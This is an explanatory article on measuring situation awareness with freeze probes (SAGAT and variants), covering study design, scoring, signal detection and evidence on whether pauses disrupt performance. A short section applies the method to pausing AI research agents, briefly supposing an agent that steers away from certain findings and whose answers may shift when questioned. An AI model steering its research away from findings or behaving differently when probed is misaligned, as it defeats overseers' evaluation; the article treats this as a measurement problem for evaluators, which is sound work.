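# Freeze probes: measuring situation awareness by pausing a task, and what the method implies for questioning AI research agents

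## What is situation awareness, and what does a freeze probe ask?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is going on in a task that keeps changing, such as flying a fighter, directing air traffic or running a nuclear power plant. A freeze probe is one way to measure it. The experimenter pauses a simulation of the task without warning, hides the displays, and asks the operator (the person doing the task) about the situation at that moment. The simulator's records contain the correct answers to most of the questions. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the American engineer Mica Endsley devised in the late 1980s.

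Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues used freeze probes in an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported in *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control* (2000). A controller sits at a radar screen and looks after a high-altitude sector for about 45 minutes. At a moment she cannot predict, the traffic stops and the screen goes blank. A computer next to her shows a map of the sector with its boundaries and navigation points but no aircraft. She has to mark where the aircraft were: those under her control, those she has handed off that are still inside her boundaries, and those about to become hers. She then answers questions about the aircraft she marked, such as which pairs have lost separation or will lose it if they stay on their present courses. (Separation is the minimum distance the rules require between aircraft; in the United States of the 1990s that was five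 miles horizontally or, below 29,000 feet, 1,000 feet vertically.) After about five minutes the radar picture comes back, she gets a few seconds to look at it, and the traffic resumes.

The question about pairs concerns the main part of the controller's job. The experiment simulated a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, and the controller steps in only if they fail. Each session contained at least one pair of aircraft that would not separate safely without her. A controller who could not name that pair during a freeze was probably not about to intervene.

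### Perception, comprehension, projection

Endsley's 1988 definition divides situation awareness (SA) into three levels. It has critics, but it is now widely used in the field. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined fourteen systematic reviews of SA measurement and found the three levels in all of them.

Level 1 is perception, or noticing the relevant elements of the situation. At this level, an air traffic controller might be asked for a particular aircraft's altitude. Level 2 is comprehension, or understanding what those elements mean for the operator's goals. To test this, the FAA team had controllers name the aircraft that were conforming to their advisories (the manoeuvres a controller had suggested), which requires comparing what each aircraft is doing with what the controller told its pilot. Level 3 is projection, or knowing what will happen next,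 such as which aircraft the controller must hand off to another sector within the next two minutes.

Comprehension (Level 2) and projection (Level 3) overlap in practice. The separation question covers pairs of aircraft that have already come too close as well as pairs that will, and the FAA team grouped the Level 2 and Level 3 queries together.

A person can do badly on one level and well on another. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) showed twenty Atlanta controllers re-creations of real incidents in which a controller had let aircraft get too close, and froze each re-creation twice. The controllers reported eight of the roughly thirteen aircraft present at a typical freeze. For those eight, they gave the right altitude, to within 300 feet, about 60% of the time and the right heading less than half the time. Yet they identified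 86% of the pairs that were too close or about to be.

Endsley and Rodgers thought the scores were more likely to show where the controllers had been directing their attention than to show that experts discard details and keep the meaning. The 86% figure is also weaker evidence than it appears. The controllers were watching someone else's traffic rather than directing their own, and Endsley and Rodgers did not score false alarms, so naming too many pairs did not lower a controller's score.

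In a commentary in Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, Charles Billings used his colleague Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is what a flawless observer could get from the available information, and actual awareness is what the operator has. Billings thought that if trained operators fall well short of what is attainable, the fault lies in their training or in how the displays present the information. If even the attainable level is too low, the information never reached them in a usable form. A freeze probe compares the operator's answers with the simulator's records, so a wrong answer alone does not show which of these problems caused it.

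### Why interrupt the task at all?

SAGAT came out of fighter cockpit design. Endsley wrote her first report on the technique in 1987, while working at the aircraft maker Northrop, and followed it in 1988 with a conference paper on designing for situation awareness. The Los Angeles Times (1987) described a new Northrop simulator in Hawthorne, California, in which engineers could move instruments and add or remove visual aids. Nine veteran pilots at computer consoles then flew the altered aircraft in a mock battle. Equipment like this makes a new layout easy to try, but the engineers still need a way to find out whether it helped the pilots understand the battle.

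*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a guide to the method, explains that researchers freeze the task instead of asking questions afterwards because people forget, reconstruct what they must have been thinking, and over-generalise. Endsley and Rodgers cite an analysis by Endsley in which 88% of major airline accidents associated with pilot error involved a problem with SA, and in 72% of those the problem lay in perception. These figures help to explain why aviation researchers wanted a measure of SA, but accident research has the same weakness as asking questions afterwards. It depends on reports written after the event, and Endsley and Rodgers warned that such reports usually draw on interviews that may be incomplete or biased.

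Pilots could instead rate their own awareness, but a pilot who never noticed the fourth enemy aircraft has no reason to lower his rating for missing it. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, add that people who performed well tend to rate their awareness as good, and that people readily forget the periods when it was poor.

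Kills and losses depend on much besides awareness, though counting them looks more objective. As Salmon, Stanton and colleagues point out in *Situation Awareness Measurement*, an expert may get acceptable results with inadequate awareness, while a novice may know very well what is going on and still do badly for lack of experience. An engineer who looked only at results could credit a display for results that came from the pilot's skill.

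The freeze probe avoids much of this because researchers ask the questions while the situation is still current, ask about facts rather than the operator's opinion of herself, and can check the answers. Endsley's paper in the Garland and Endsley volume lists early uses in evaluating avionics, display designs and display hardware. However, somebody has to stop the task, so it usually has to be a simulation.

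### The other ways to measure awareness

Moens and colleagues counted 38 tools for measuring SA and sorted them into four families. In self-ratings, operators judge their own awareness, usually on a scale after the trial. The most common self-rating tool is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which includes items on how changeable the situation was and how much mental capacity the person had to spare. In observer ratings, an expert watches the operator at work and scores behaviour that seems to reveal awareness. In probing techniques, operators answer factual questions about the situation. These techniques include freeze probes, given while the task is paused, and real-time probes, given while it keeps running. Physiological measures use bodily signals such as eye movements or brain activity. An eye tracker can record that a controller looked at an aircraft, but not whether she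 noticed it.

The FAA experiment used several of these measures on the same ten controllers. Besides the freezes, an experimenter playing the controller of a neighbouring sector asked them questions over their headsets while the radar was in full view. The controllers filled in SART after each session, and an experienced controller who had watched them rated their attention and awareness. If all of these measured the same thing, the scores should have risen and fallen together, but they mostly did not. The team, led by SAGAT's inventor, Endsley, declined to draw any conclusion about which techniques were valid. Ten people is a small sample, and the team had not designed the experiment to validate the measures, but the results are still a reason not to treat any one score as "the" measure of situation awareness.

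Moens and colleagues suggest SAGAT as current best practice, though they note concerns about how practical it is to use. In the reviews they examined, probing techniques, and SAGAT above all, had the most extensive evidence of validity. They found only limited evidence of any kind for most of the 38 tools, and researchers still dispute whether SA is a single thing that a tool could measure.

### What makes a measure good?

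Arguments about freeze probes often refer to validity and reliability. Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, in this case SA and not, say, a good memory for numbers. Reliability is the extent to which it gives the same result under the same conditions. A measure can be reliable without being valid. If a set of queries tested only memory for callsigns, the same controllers might score highest every time, but the experimenter would learn very little about their awareness of the traffic. The best-known reliability figures for SAGAT, which Salmon and colleagues report from a later publication by Endsley, are correlations between repeated tests of .92 to .99, which are very high but come from only four people.

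Sensitivity is how often a measure detects a difference that researchers had good reason to expect, such as between a cluttered display and a clear one. Predictive validity is how strongly the scores correlate with task performance.

Intrusiveness and reactivity are both harms that measuring can do, and they are easily confused. Intrusiveness is the probe's effect on later performance or workload in the task. For example, a controller might lose track of the traffic during a five-minute freeze and then miss a conflict. Reactivity is a question's effect on the knowledge or judgment it is meant to measure. If a query asks which aircraft will run into bad weather, a controller who had given the weather no thought may start to watch it once the radar returns. Her next answer about weather will then be better than it would have been without the question. Her handling of the traffic might not suffer,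 and might even improve, so an experimenter who checked only for worse performance would miss the change.

Salmon and colleagues list three requirements that Endsley set for any technique that measures SA: it must measure only SA, be sensitive enough to detect changes in it, and not alter it in the process. In her 1995 *Human Factors* article, *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley presented two studies of validity and intrusiveness and concluded that the interruptions did not intrude on normal performance. Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected the same year that halting a simulation to question the pilot probably disturbs what the investigator hopes to observe.

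### The same problem with an AI research agent

That objection also applies when the operator is an AI research agent, which is a language model that plans, runs and interprets experiments through tools, over many steps. Its trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results in one run. Its context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, so at each step the agent works from its instructions and whatever part of the trajectory is in the window.

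Suppose such an agent has spent two hundred steps investigating why a training method fails, and still has two possible explanations. An evaluator who wants to judge its research sense, or to check whether it steers away from certain findings, might pause the run and ask which direction it would pursue next. The simulator records the correct altitude, so the controller's answer can be checked. The agent's answer is harder to check because it hasn't made the choice yet, and the closest substitute for a record is what it would have done if no one had asked. The evaluator therefore has to know whether the answer reflects the agent's normal judgment or was partly produced by the question. If the question and answer stay in the context window when the run resumes, they also become part of the information the agent works from.

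## How is a SAGAT study designed, run and scored?

Before running a SAGAT study, researchers work out what an operator ought to know at any given moment, usually through a goal-directed task analysis. They interview experienced operators and list the goals of the job, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. This information makes up the job's SA requirements, and the researchers write their queries from it.

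One of an air traffic controller's goals is to keep aircraft apart. To meet it, she has to decide whether to send a new instruction to two aircraft whose paths cross. For that decision, she needs to know each aircraft's altitude, heading and speed, how the distance between them compares with the legal minimum, and how close they will come if neither pilot turns. A single decision therefore yields queries about perception, comprehension and projection. None of these requirements refers to a particular screen, which matters because researchers often use SAGAT to compare an old display with a new one, and a list based on the old display would favour that display.

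The analysis takes a lot of work, which Endsley acknowledges as a drawback of the method in her chapter in Garland and Endsley. By 1995 researchers had SAGAT queries for fighter aircraft, an advanced bomber and high-altitude air traffic control, but anyone who wanted to study drivers or factory supervisors had to start with a new analysis.

### Writing the queries

One way to turn a requirement such as "know what the water level is doing" into a question is to ask about trends instead of exact readings. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, did this when they adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms as the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), described in their chapter of Garland and Endsley. For example, an operator says how the level in the pressuriser (the vessel that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure) has changed compared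 with the recent past, choosing between "increase", "same" and "decrease". The operator also compares the present level with normal and predicts what it will do over the next few minutes. With 35 such quantities and three time frames, the inventory has 105 questions.

The wording of a probe can give away the answer, especially in true/false statements, as McGuinness (2004) explains in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*. He used such statements in a 2003 multinational military exercise, in which teams in five countries worked online to build a picture of a fictional crisis. Half of the statements had to be false, and the easy way to write a false statement is to negate a true one, but readers can often tell. So McGuinness's team first asked people who knew nothing about the scenario how likely each statement was to be true, and rewrote any statement they could guess from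 the wording alone. A German analyst then checked that non-native speakers of English would understand each statement, and an intelligence specialist judged whether it mattered to the operation. The team used only statements that passed all three checks.

The first check takes little effort and would also help with multiple-choice questions. If people who have never seen the traffic can pick the right altitude 60% of the time because the other options are absurd, a controller who scores 65% has shown very little awareness.

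### Running the trials

Participants practise before the experimenter records any data. Endsley (1995, in Garland and Endsley) recommends that the experimenter explain how to answer each query and then run several training trials with frequent freezes. People are usually comfortable with the procedure after three to five practice freezes. Without practice, early scores would partly reflect confusion about the questions and would rise as that confusion wore off. An experimenter who always tested a new display second might then credit the display with the improvement.

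The experimenter also tells participants to do the job as they normally would and to treat the queries as secondary.

The freezes come at random times, because people who can predict a freeze can prepare for it. Endsley's informal rule is to wait three to five minutes before the first freeze, so that participants can build up a picture of the situation, and to leave at least a minute between freezes. Three freezes in a fifteen-minute trial caused no trouble in one of her experiments, and she knew of no upper limit on the number.

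Random timing also means that many freezes will fall in quiet moments. For researchers who care mainly about emergencies, Endsley suggests keeping the timing random and sorting the answers afterwards by what was happening at each freeze. Catching enough emergencies this way takes more freezes, but if the simulation froze whenever an emergency began, participants would work out the pattern.

At each freeze, the experimenter blanks the displays or, as Collier and Follesø did, turns the operators away from them. If several people share a simulation, the experimenter questions all of them at once, forbids talking, and restarts the task for everyone together.

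Experimenters rarely have time to ask every query, so the computer selects some at random for each freeze. Collier and Follesø asked twelve of their 105 questions at a time, drawn so that they were spread evenly over the plant's processes and the three time frames. Random selection makes scores comparable across people, displays and scenarios. It also stops participants from concentrating on a few facts they know will come up. Experimenters who need a particular query at every freeze can include it, but should add a random sample of the others. They can leave out queries that the simulation cannot support, such as a question about malfunctions when nothing in the simulator ever breaks.

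Endsley wants participants to attempt questions even when they seem irrelevant. A pilot who has not noticed a new enemy aircraft may think a question about that part of the sky is unimportant, but the question is meant to detect that he missed the aircraft. Participants who are unsure should guess. They may skip a question they cannot answer, but a skipped question counts as wrong, so guessing cannot lower their score.

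Endsley recommends ending each freeze after a set time, even if questions remain, so that slow answerers do not get longer breaks than fast ones. She reports using freezes of up to two minutes without difficulty, considerably shorter than the five-minute freezes in the FAA experiment. If researchers also want to measure performance, she suggests running half of the trials without freezes to check that the interruptions have not changed it.

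Endsley thought SAGAT might be usable outside the simulator, by questioning one pilot in flight while another flew the aircraft, but only with extreme caution. She also describes an adaptation by Sheehy and colleagues, who filmed a nuclear control room, showed the tapes to people who had not been there, and paused them for queries. This removes the danger and most of the expense. However, people watching a recording have no decisions to make, so their awareness may differ from that of the people who were running the plant.

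### Marking the answers

An answer is correct if it falls within a tolerance band around the true value, which the simulation computer stored at the freeze. Endsley's example is groundspeed, where an error of 10 miles per hour might be acceptable. With that band, errors of 11 and 200 miles per hour are both marked wrong, so a numerical error score would preserve more information. Endsley found right-or-wrong marking easier to work with.

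The choice of band affects the scores. If the band is very wide, nearly everyone gets the query right on both displays, and if it is very narrow, nearly everyone gets it wrong. Either way, the experimenter cannot tell the displays apart. A sensible band is about as wide as the smallest error that would affect the operator's decisions, so the task analysis should help set it.

The computer may not hold the answers to higher-level queries. A flight simulator, for example, does not record which enemy aircraft is the greatest threat. For these queries, an experienced observer with access to all the information supplies the answer that a person with perfect knowledge would give. The participant's score then depends partly on the observer, and two good observers might disagree.

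Projection queries are also difficult to score because operators can act on their predictions and change the outcome. Collier and Follesø marked SACRI answers against the plant's recorded trends. If an operator predicts at a freeze that the pressuriser level will fall, and then acts to stop it falling once the simulation resumes, the record will show a steady level. Her answer would be marked wrong, even though it may have been right about the plant as it stood.

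Each answer is right or wrong, so the result for a query is a proportion, such as 42 correct out of 60. The spread of proportions depends on their size, which violates the assumptions of analysis of variance, the usual test for comparing averages between conditions. Endsley suggests either applying an arcsine transformation, which evens out the spread, or using a test meant for counts, such as chi-square.

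### One score or many?

Adding up all the correct answers to give each display a single SA score can be misleading. In this invented example, controllers try an old and a new radar display, and researchers collect 60 answers to each of two queries on each display.

| Query (invented data) | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| What is this aircraft's altitude? | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
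| Which sector will it enter next? | 42 of 60 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Both combined | 72 of 120 (60%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |

With the new display, the controllers know more about altitudes and less about where the aircraft are going, but their combined score is unchanged. Perhaps the display prints altitudes in large figures that cover the route lines, a problem an engineer could probably fix if she knew about it. The example also shows why Endsley advises asking about the whole job. If the researchers had asked only about altitude, they would have reported a 20-point improvement in awareness when the controllers had only shifted their attention.

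Separate scores need a lot of data, though. The standard error of a proportion is roughly how much it would typically vary between repetitions of the study. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true proportion and n is the number of answers. If p is 50%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points with 60 answers and about 16 with 10.

The comparison between displays is noisier still, because both proportions vary. With 60 answers on each display, the difference between 50% and 70% has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 20-point change is unlikely to be chance. With 10 answers on each, the standard error is about 21 points, and a change of 20 could easily be chance. Endsley wrote in 1995 that 30 to 60 answers per query for each design had been adequate in studies where the same people tried every design. For this example, 30 looks too small, because the standard error is about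 12 points and a 20-point difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These calculations treat every answer as independent, which is not quite right when a few people supply all of them. Comparing each person's scores on the two displays removes some of the noise, which is one reason to have everyone use both.

Suppose there are 30 queries and each freeze has room for 10 (invented numbers again). Each query then comes up in a third of the freezes, so collecting 60 answers to every query takes 180 freezes per display. With twelve controllers and three freezes a session, each controller has to work five sessions on each of the two displays. At 45 minutes a session, each controller spends seven and a half hours on simulated traffic, before training. Time demands like this help explain why researchers combine queries, or ask them only once, at the end of the trial.

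Asking a single set of questions at the end yields fewer answers, and participants can anticipate the questions. A combined score can hide real changes that cancel each other out, as in the table.

Scoring queries separately makes a false positive more likely. A researcher who tests ten queries, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has about a 40% chance of at least one if the queries are independent. Researchers can limit false positives by naming in advance the queries whose scores they expect to change.

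It is often hard to tell which procedure produced a published score. Moens and colleagues found that most of the fourteen reviews they examined gave no details of how researchers had administered the tools. Two studies may both report a "SAGAT score" even though one used unannounced freezes and random queries and the other handed out a questionnaire at the end.

### Separating knowledge from a tendency to say yes

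The percentage of correct answers depends partly on how much operators know and partly on how readily they report a change, and more data will not fix this weakness. Suppose a nuclear operator answers "increase" or "decrease" to every question about the plant. She will catch every real change but also report many that never happened. A colleague who reports a change only when he is certain will miss some but raise few false alarms.

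Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It sorts answers into four kinds. In SACRI, a hit is a real change that the operator reports, and a miss is one she does not. A false alarm is a report of a change that did not happen, and a correct rejection is an answer of "same" when nothing significant has changed. The hit rate is the share of real changes that she reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged quantities that she reports as changing.

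The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence in the person's mind, and that she says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Real changes produce more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. The standard measure of how well she tells them apart is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations:

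d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who is only guessing has a d′ of 0, however often she says yes, because her hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal.

In the 2003 exercise that McGuinness describes, a hit meant accepting a true statement and a false alarm meant accepting a false one. One national team, Team A, accepted 81% of the true statements, while the other four teams averaged 68%. It also accepted 45% of the false statements. The z-value of 0.81 is about 0.88 and that of 0.45 is about −0.13, so d′ is 0.88 + 0.13, or roughly 1.0. McGuinness reports team averages between 1.1 and 1.3. The small gap probably arises because an average of individual d′ scores need not equal the d′ of the averaged rates. Team A was no better than the others at telling true statements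 from false ones. It looked best on hits alone because it was readier to say "true".

A second statistic, β, measures that readiness. A value of 1 is neutral, and lower values mean the person accepts statements more easily. Team A's β was 0.7, and the other teams were neutral or somewhat cautious.

The signal detection analysis did not clearly improve on an ordinary percentage in this case. All five teams answered about 71% of the statements correctly, so a researcher who just counted correct answers would also have concluded that they were equally aware. McGuinness used equal numbers of true and false statements, so no one could gain by always saying "true". The analysis did reveal the difference in bias. An intelligence officer might want to know that a team tends to believe doubtful reports, although McGuinness leaves open whether the bias reflects something about the people or only how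 they answer probes.

SACRI uses a related statistic called A′, which does not assume that the evidence follows normal curves. When the hit rate H is at least as high as the false-alarm rate F, a common formula is A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F)). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Team A's rates would give about 0.77.

Collier and Follesø's early results with A′, reported in Garland and Endsley, were promising but came from very few people. Six research staff scored in nearly the same order as Collier and Follesø had ranked them for competence beforehand. Scores also fell just after something went wrong in the simulated plant, when operators would be expected to lose track. In a test of an alarm display, the three more knowledgeable participants unexpectedly scored higher while a text list of alarms had stopped updating (0.81) than after it started working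 again (0.62). Collier and Follesø suggested that the live list, on top of a graphical overview, gave these participants too much information, and they called for the finding to be confirmed. With only three participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

They also found no significant correlations between scores for past, present and future questions, and took this as evidence that SACRI measures separate components of SA. Very noisy scores would not correlate either, and a freeze with twelve questions has only about four for each time frame. One scenario had thirteen freezes, which gives 156 answers, but the inventory has 105 questions, so each was answered only once or twice. SACRI has to pool its questions to get a usable score, and pooling can hide the sort of trade-off shown in the radar example.

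### Confidence, weights and partial displays

McGuinness's full method, QUASA, adds a confidence rating to each true/false answer, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. He measures confidence because a commander who knows he is badly informed can send out a patrol, whereas one who is badly informed but confident will probably go ahead. A person is overconfident if their average confidence is higher than their proportion of correct answers. McGuinness cites a driving study by Lee and colleagues in which older drivers answered slightly fewer questions correctly than younger ones and were clearly overconfident.

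In the 2003 exercise every team came out underconfident, and Team A most of all, with confidence of about 0.45 against accuracy of about 0.7, a gap of 0.26. The scale may explain part of this. McGuinness had told participants to mark "very low" when they were guessing, but guesses on true/false questions are right about half the time. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem with a scale that started at 50%. McGuinness said his scale was under review, and he was considering a simple choice between high and low confidence.

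His exercise also differed from SAGAT in its timing. Participants received five probes every two hours, so they could expect them, and he relied on telling them not to consult the database or one another. That may be reasonable in a two-week exercise where the situation changes slowly, but in air combat, a pilot who knew when the questions were coming could prepare for them. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018) also uses signal detection theory to measure SA, under a confusingly similar name.

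Two other variants come from air traffic control. SALSA, a German method, weights queries by relevance, because a controller does not need to know everything about every aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to meet, their altitudes matter a great deal, but the altitude of a third that is leaving the sector on its own hardly matters. Plain SAGAT scoring would count all three answers equally and penalise a controller for rightly ignoring the third. SAVANT, from the FAA, keeps part of the display visible during the questions, so the controller has less to remember. It also times the answers, so researchers can distinguish someone who knows the answer at once from someone who has to work it out.

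Weighting makes the score depend more on whoever sets the weights, but every version of the method relies partly on expert judgment. Experts supply the goals and decisions in the task analysis, say which queries matter, and often decide how close an answer has to be to count as correct. McGuinness warns that irrelevant queries would only measure how well people answer arbitrary questions, and he relied on an intelligence specialist to guard against this. Collier and Follesø had a licensed crew from the Loviisa plant in Finland review SACRI item by item, and the crew concluded that it covered the key signs of change in a range of disturbances. Such a review can catch a pointless question but is less likely to reveal that one is missing, because operators who learned the job on the same control panels may all have learned to overlook the same thing.

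## Does stopping the task change how people perform it?

A freeze could affect performance in several ways. A controller who returns to her radar after two minutes of questions may have forgotten what she was about to do. Or she may perform better because the pause gave her time to think. If she knows a freeze could come at any moment, she may also work differently from the start, even in sessions without a freeze, perhaps by memorising altitudes.

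Endsley published two experiments that looked for such effects, both in simulated air combat.

### More stops and longer stops

In the first experiment, one of the two studies in Endsley's 1995 article, participants flew combat scenarios with no stops or with one, two or three stops of 30, 60 or 120 seconds each. The scenarios lasted 20 minutes according to her later review, or 15 according to her chapter in Garland and Endsley. Three two-minute stops are a lot of interruption for a scenario of either length.

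She varied the number and length of the stops so she could check whether performance was worse in scenarios with stops than in those without, and whether it got steadily worse as the stops became longer and more frequent. She found no ill effect from as many as three stops in a trial, or from stops as long as two minutes.

Endsley also tested freezes as long as the FAA team's five minutes, but in the other study in the 1995 article, which measured whether people could still report the situation after a delay. A controller might remember the traffic after five minutes and still be slow to get back to work. Moens and colleagues now advise researchers to keep each freeze to two minutes or less and to leave three to six minutes between freezes, longer than the one-minute gap Endsley allowed in 1995.

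### The effect of expecting a freeze

If pilots fly more cautiously because they know a freeze may come in any trial, they will be just as cautious in the trials that happen to run without one. An experimenter who compares the two sets of trials will find no difference, even though the method has changed how the pilots fly.

Endsley's second experiment dealt with this problem by changing what she told the pilots. She described it in her chapter in Garland and Endsley, and a study she reported in 2000 has the same design and is probably the same one. In a third of the trials, she told the pilots that she would measure only their performance. In the other two thirds, she told them that a stop might come, and in half of those trials the simulation did stop once, at a random moment, for two minutes. There were therefore three conditions:

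| What the pilot heard beforehand | What happened | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | No freeze | 30 |
| Possibly a freeze | No freeze | 30 |
| Possibly a freeze | One two-minute freeze | 30 |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of expecting a freeze, and the difference between the last two rows is the effect of having one.

Six former military fighter pilots took part. They averaged about 2,800 flying hours, and two had been in combat. Each flew five trials in each condition, in random order. In each trial, the pilot flew alone into enemy territory against four computer-controlled fighters and had to shoot down as many as he could while staying alive. Endsley counted kills and losses.

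The number of kills was almost identical in the three conditions (p = .861). If the conditions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 86% of the time. Losses varied a little more (p = .223). They were slightly higher when pilots expected a freeze that never came, which could mean that waiting for the questions distracted them, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The pilots said that the warning was irrelevant to them. Endsley concluded that neither a freeze nor the threat of one had a significant effect on performance, and that the pilots had not been preparing for the questions, even unconsciously.

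The design is good, but the conclusion is stronger than 90 trials can support. Suppose pilots normally lost half their fights and freezes raised this to two-thirds. That would be a serious disturbance, but with 30 trials in each condition, a comparison of the two rates would reach statistical significance only about one time in four.

The analysis probably made real effects harder to find. Endsley analyzed the 90 trials as if 90 different people had each flown one, so differences in skill between the six pilots stayed in the data as noise. Because every pilot flew in all three conditions, she could have removed much of that noise by comparing each pilot with himself. Even then, the study would have covered only six veterans, who may recover from an interruption more easily than trainees do.

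Kills and losses are also coarse measures, and a small disruption might not change them. A pilot might need ten seconds to find the enemy again after a freeze and still win the fight.

There is a further problem with the baseline. The order of trials was random, so many of the trials with no freeze and no warning came after the same pilot had already sat through several rounds of questions. If answering questions changed how he flew for the rest of the day, the change would appear in the baseline too, and the comparison would understate it. An experimenter can avoid this by never questioning one group of pilots at all, but then has to allow for differences between the groups. (With an AI agent, one can copy the run before asking anything.)

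### The later studies

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), Endsley collected eleven studies that checked whether SAGAT affected performance. None found that it made performance worse.

One study in her review, Loft and colleagues (2015), found that workload rose by 2.4% with SAGAT. If that is a relative increase, it would move a rating of 50 to about 51, which few researchers would worry about. But workload is worth checking even when performance holds steady, because skilled people can often make up for a disturbance by trying harder. A controller who has to concentrate much harder after a freeze to keep aircraft apart has still been affected by it, and might be less able to cope if something else went wrong.

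In Kraemer and Süß (2015), participants appeared to perform better with freezes. However, trial order confounded the comparison, so the improvement could have come from practice. Practice could also have hidden harm from the freezes. For example, if practice raised scores by ten points and freezes lowered them by four, scores would still rise by six. The study therefore provides no good evidence that freezes help and little evidence that they are harmless.

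### Why a freeze might be less disruptive than other interruptions

Freezes do little measurable harm, which is a little surprising because much shorter interruptions can disrupt other kinds of work. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had people repeat a procedure with steps in a fixed order and interrupted them with a brief typing task. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it.

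Endsley's explanation is that SAGAT queries keep operators thinking about the situation. For example, an air traffic controller who spends a freeze marking aircraft on a map and deciding which pairs will conflict is still thinking about her traffic. The typing task was unrelated to the procedure, so people had to put the procedure out of mind and then find their place again.

This is plausible, but the two kinds of study differ in other ways too. In a fixed procedure, people have to remember which step comes next, whereas a controller can see most of what she needs on the radar when it returns.

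They also measured performance at different times. Altmann and his colleagues looked at what people did immediately after an interruption, whereas Endsley counted kills and losses over a whole trial. Suppose a freeze doubles a controller's error rate, but only for the first 30 seconds after the traffic resumes. In a session with three freezes and 15 minutes of running traffic, those periods make up a tenth of the running time, so her total errors rise by only 10%. A study that counted errors over the whole session could easily miss that increase, but one that recorded the 30 seconds after each freeze separately would have a much better chance of finding it.

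One could test Endsley's explanation by comparing four groups. The first works without a pause, the second pauses to answer SA queries, the third pauses for the same time to do mental arithmetic, and the fourth pauses and does nothing. If she is right, the arithmetic group should do worse than the group that answers queries. If those two groups do equally well, something other than the queries protects performance, perhaps a display that makes it easy to resume the task.

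Her explanation also makes the finding harder to interpret. If queries help people keep track of the situation, a freeze harms performance by interrupting the task and helps it by prompting rehearsal, and a study that measures only final performance can't separate the two effects. They might cancel out in one task and not in another. A reactor operator who gets two minutes to think about slowly changing pressures may benefit from the pause, while a pilot interrupted mid-turn in a dogfight may fly worse afterward. So even a precise finding of no overall effect in air combat would not establish that the same is true in other jobs.

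### What eleven null results can show

When a study fails to find an effect, either there is no effect or the study had too little statistical power to detect it. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the amount of data and the size of the effect, and falls with noise.

Suppose that freezes harm performance and that each of the eleven studies had 41% power to detect the harm, well below the usual standard of 80%. Each study would then have a 59% chance of missing the harm. If the studies are independent, the chance that all eleven would miss it is 0.59^11, or about 0.3%. Even at that low power, eleven null results would be strong evidence against the harm.

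If each study had only 10% power, the chance that all eleven would miss the effect is 0.9^11, or about 31%, so eleven misses would not be surprising.

If freezes were harmless, the usual test would still falsely find harm about 2.5% of the time, so all eleven studies would find no harm about 76% of the time. That result is therefore about 250 times as likely if freezes are harmless as it is if they do harm that each study had 41% power to detect. For harm that each study had only 10% power to detect, the ratio is about 2.4, which is very weak evidence that freezes are harmless.

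The record is therefore strong evidence against large effects, but small ones could have gone undetected. How large an effect a study could miss depends on the study's size and how noisy its data are, and a count of significant results doesn't account for either.

Moens and colleagues report that six of fifteen studies (40%) of SPAM, which uses real-time probes, found harm to performance or workload. If SAGAT did as much harm and researchers were equally good at detecting it, there would be only about a 0.4% chance of all eleven SAGAT studies finding no harm. This is decent evidence that freezes are less disruptive than SPAM. It is weaker evidence that they do no harm at all, because some of the studies may have used different tasks and samples, and some may have been much better than others at detecting harm.

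The eleven studies may also be unrepresentative, because researchers who find that their own measure has spoiled an experiment may fix the procedure and start again without publishing the failure. Moens and colleagues also note that the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity came from reviews by Endsley herself. This worries them less than it might, because those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that one person produced the data, but it would still be better for someone other than Endsley to select and classify the studies.

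Pooling the estimates would be better than counting how many studies found a significant effect. If each of eleven studies measured the effect on losses with a standard error of 13 percentage points, none would be very informative alone. Combined, they would have a standard error of about 4 points, assuming they all measured the same effect. Pooling is harder in practice because studies of submarines and fighters report different outcomes on different scales. But eleven inconclusive studies can together provide a fairly conclusive estimate, and researchers lose that information when they record each result only as "no significant effect".

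### Testing for the absence of an effect

An ordinary significance test assumes that freezes have no effect (the null hypothesis) and checks whether the data contradict this. A small, noisy study rarely contradicts it, even if freezes do have an effect, so a researcher who hopes to find no effect is more likely to get that result from a bad experiment. In her chapter in Garland and Endsley, Endsley wrote that her data supported the null hypothesis, but strictly they only failed to reject it.

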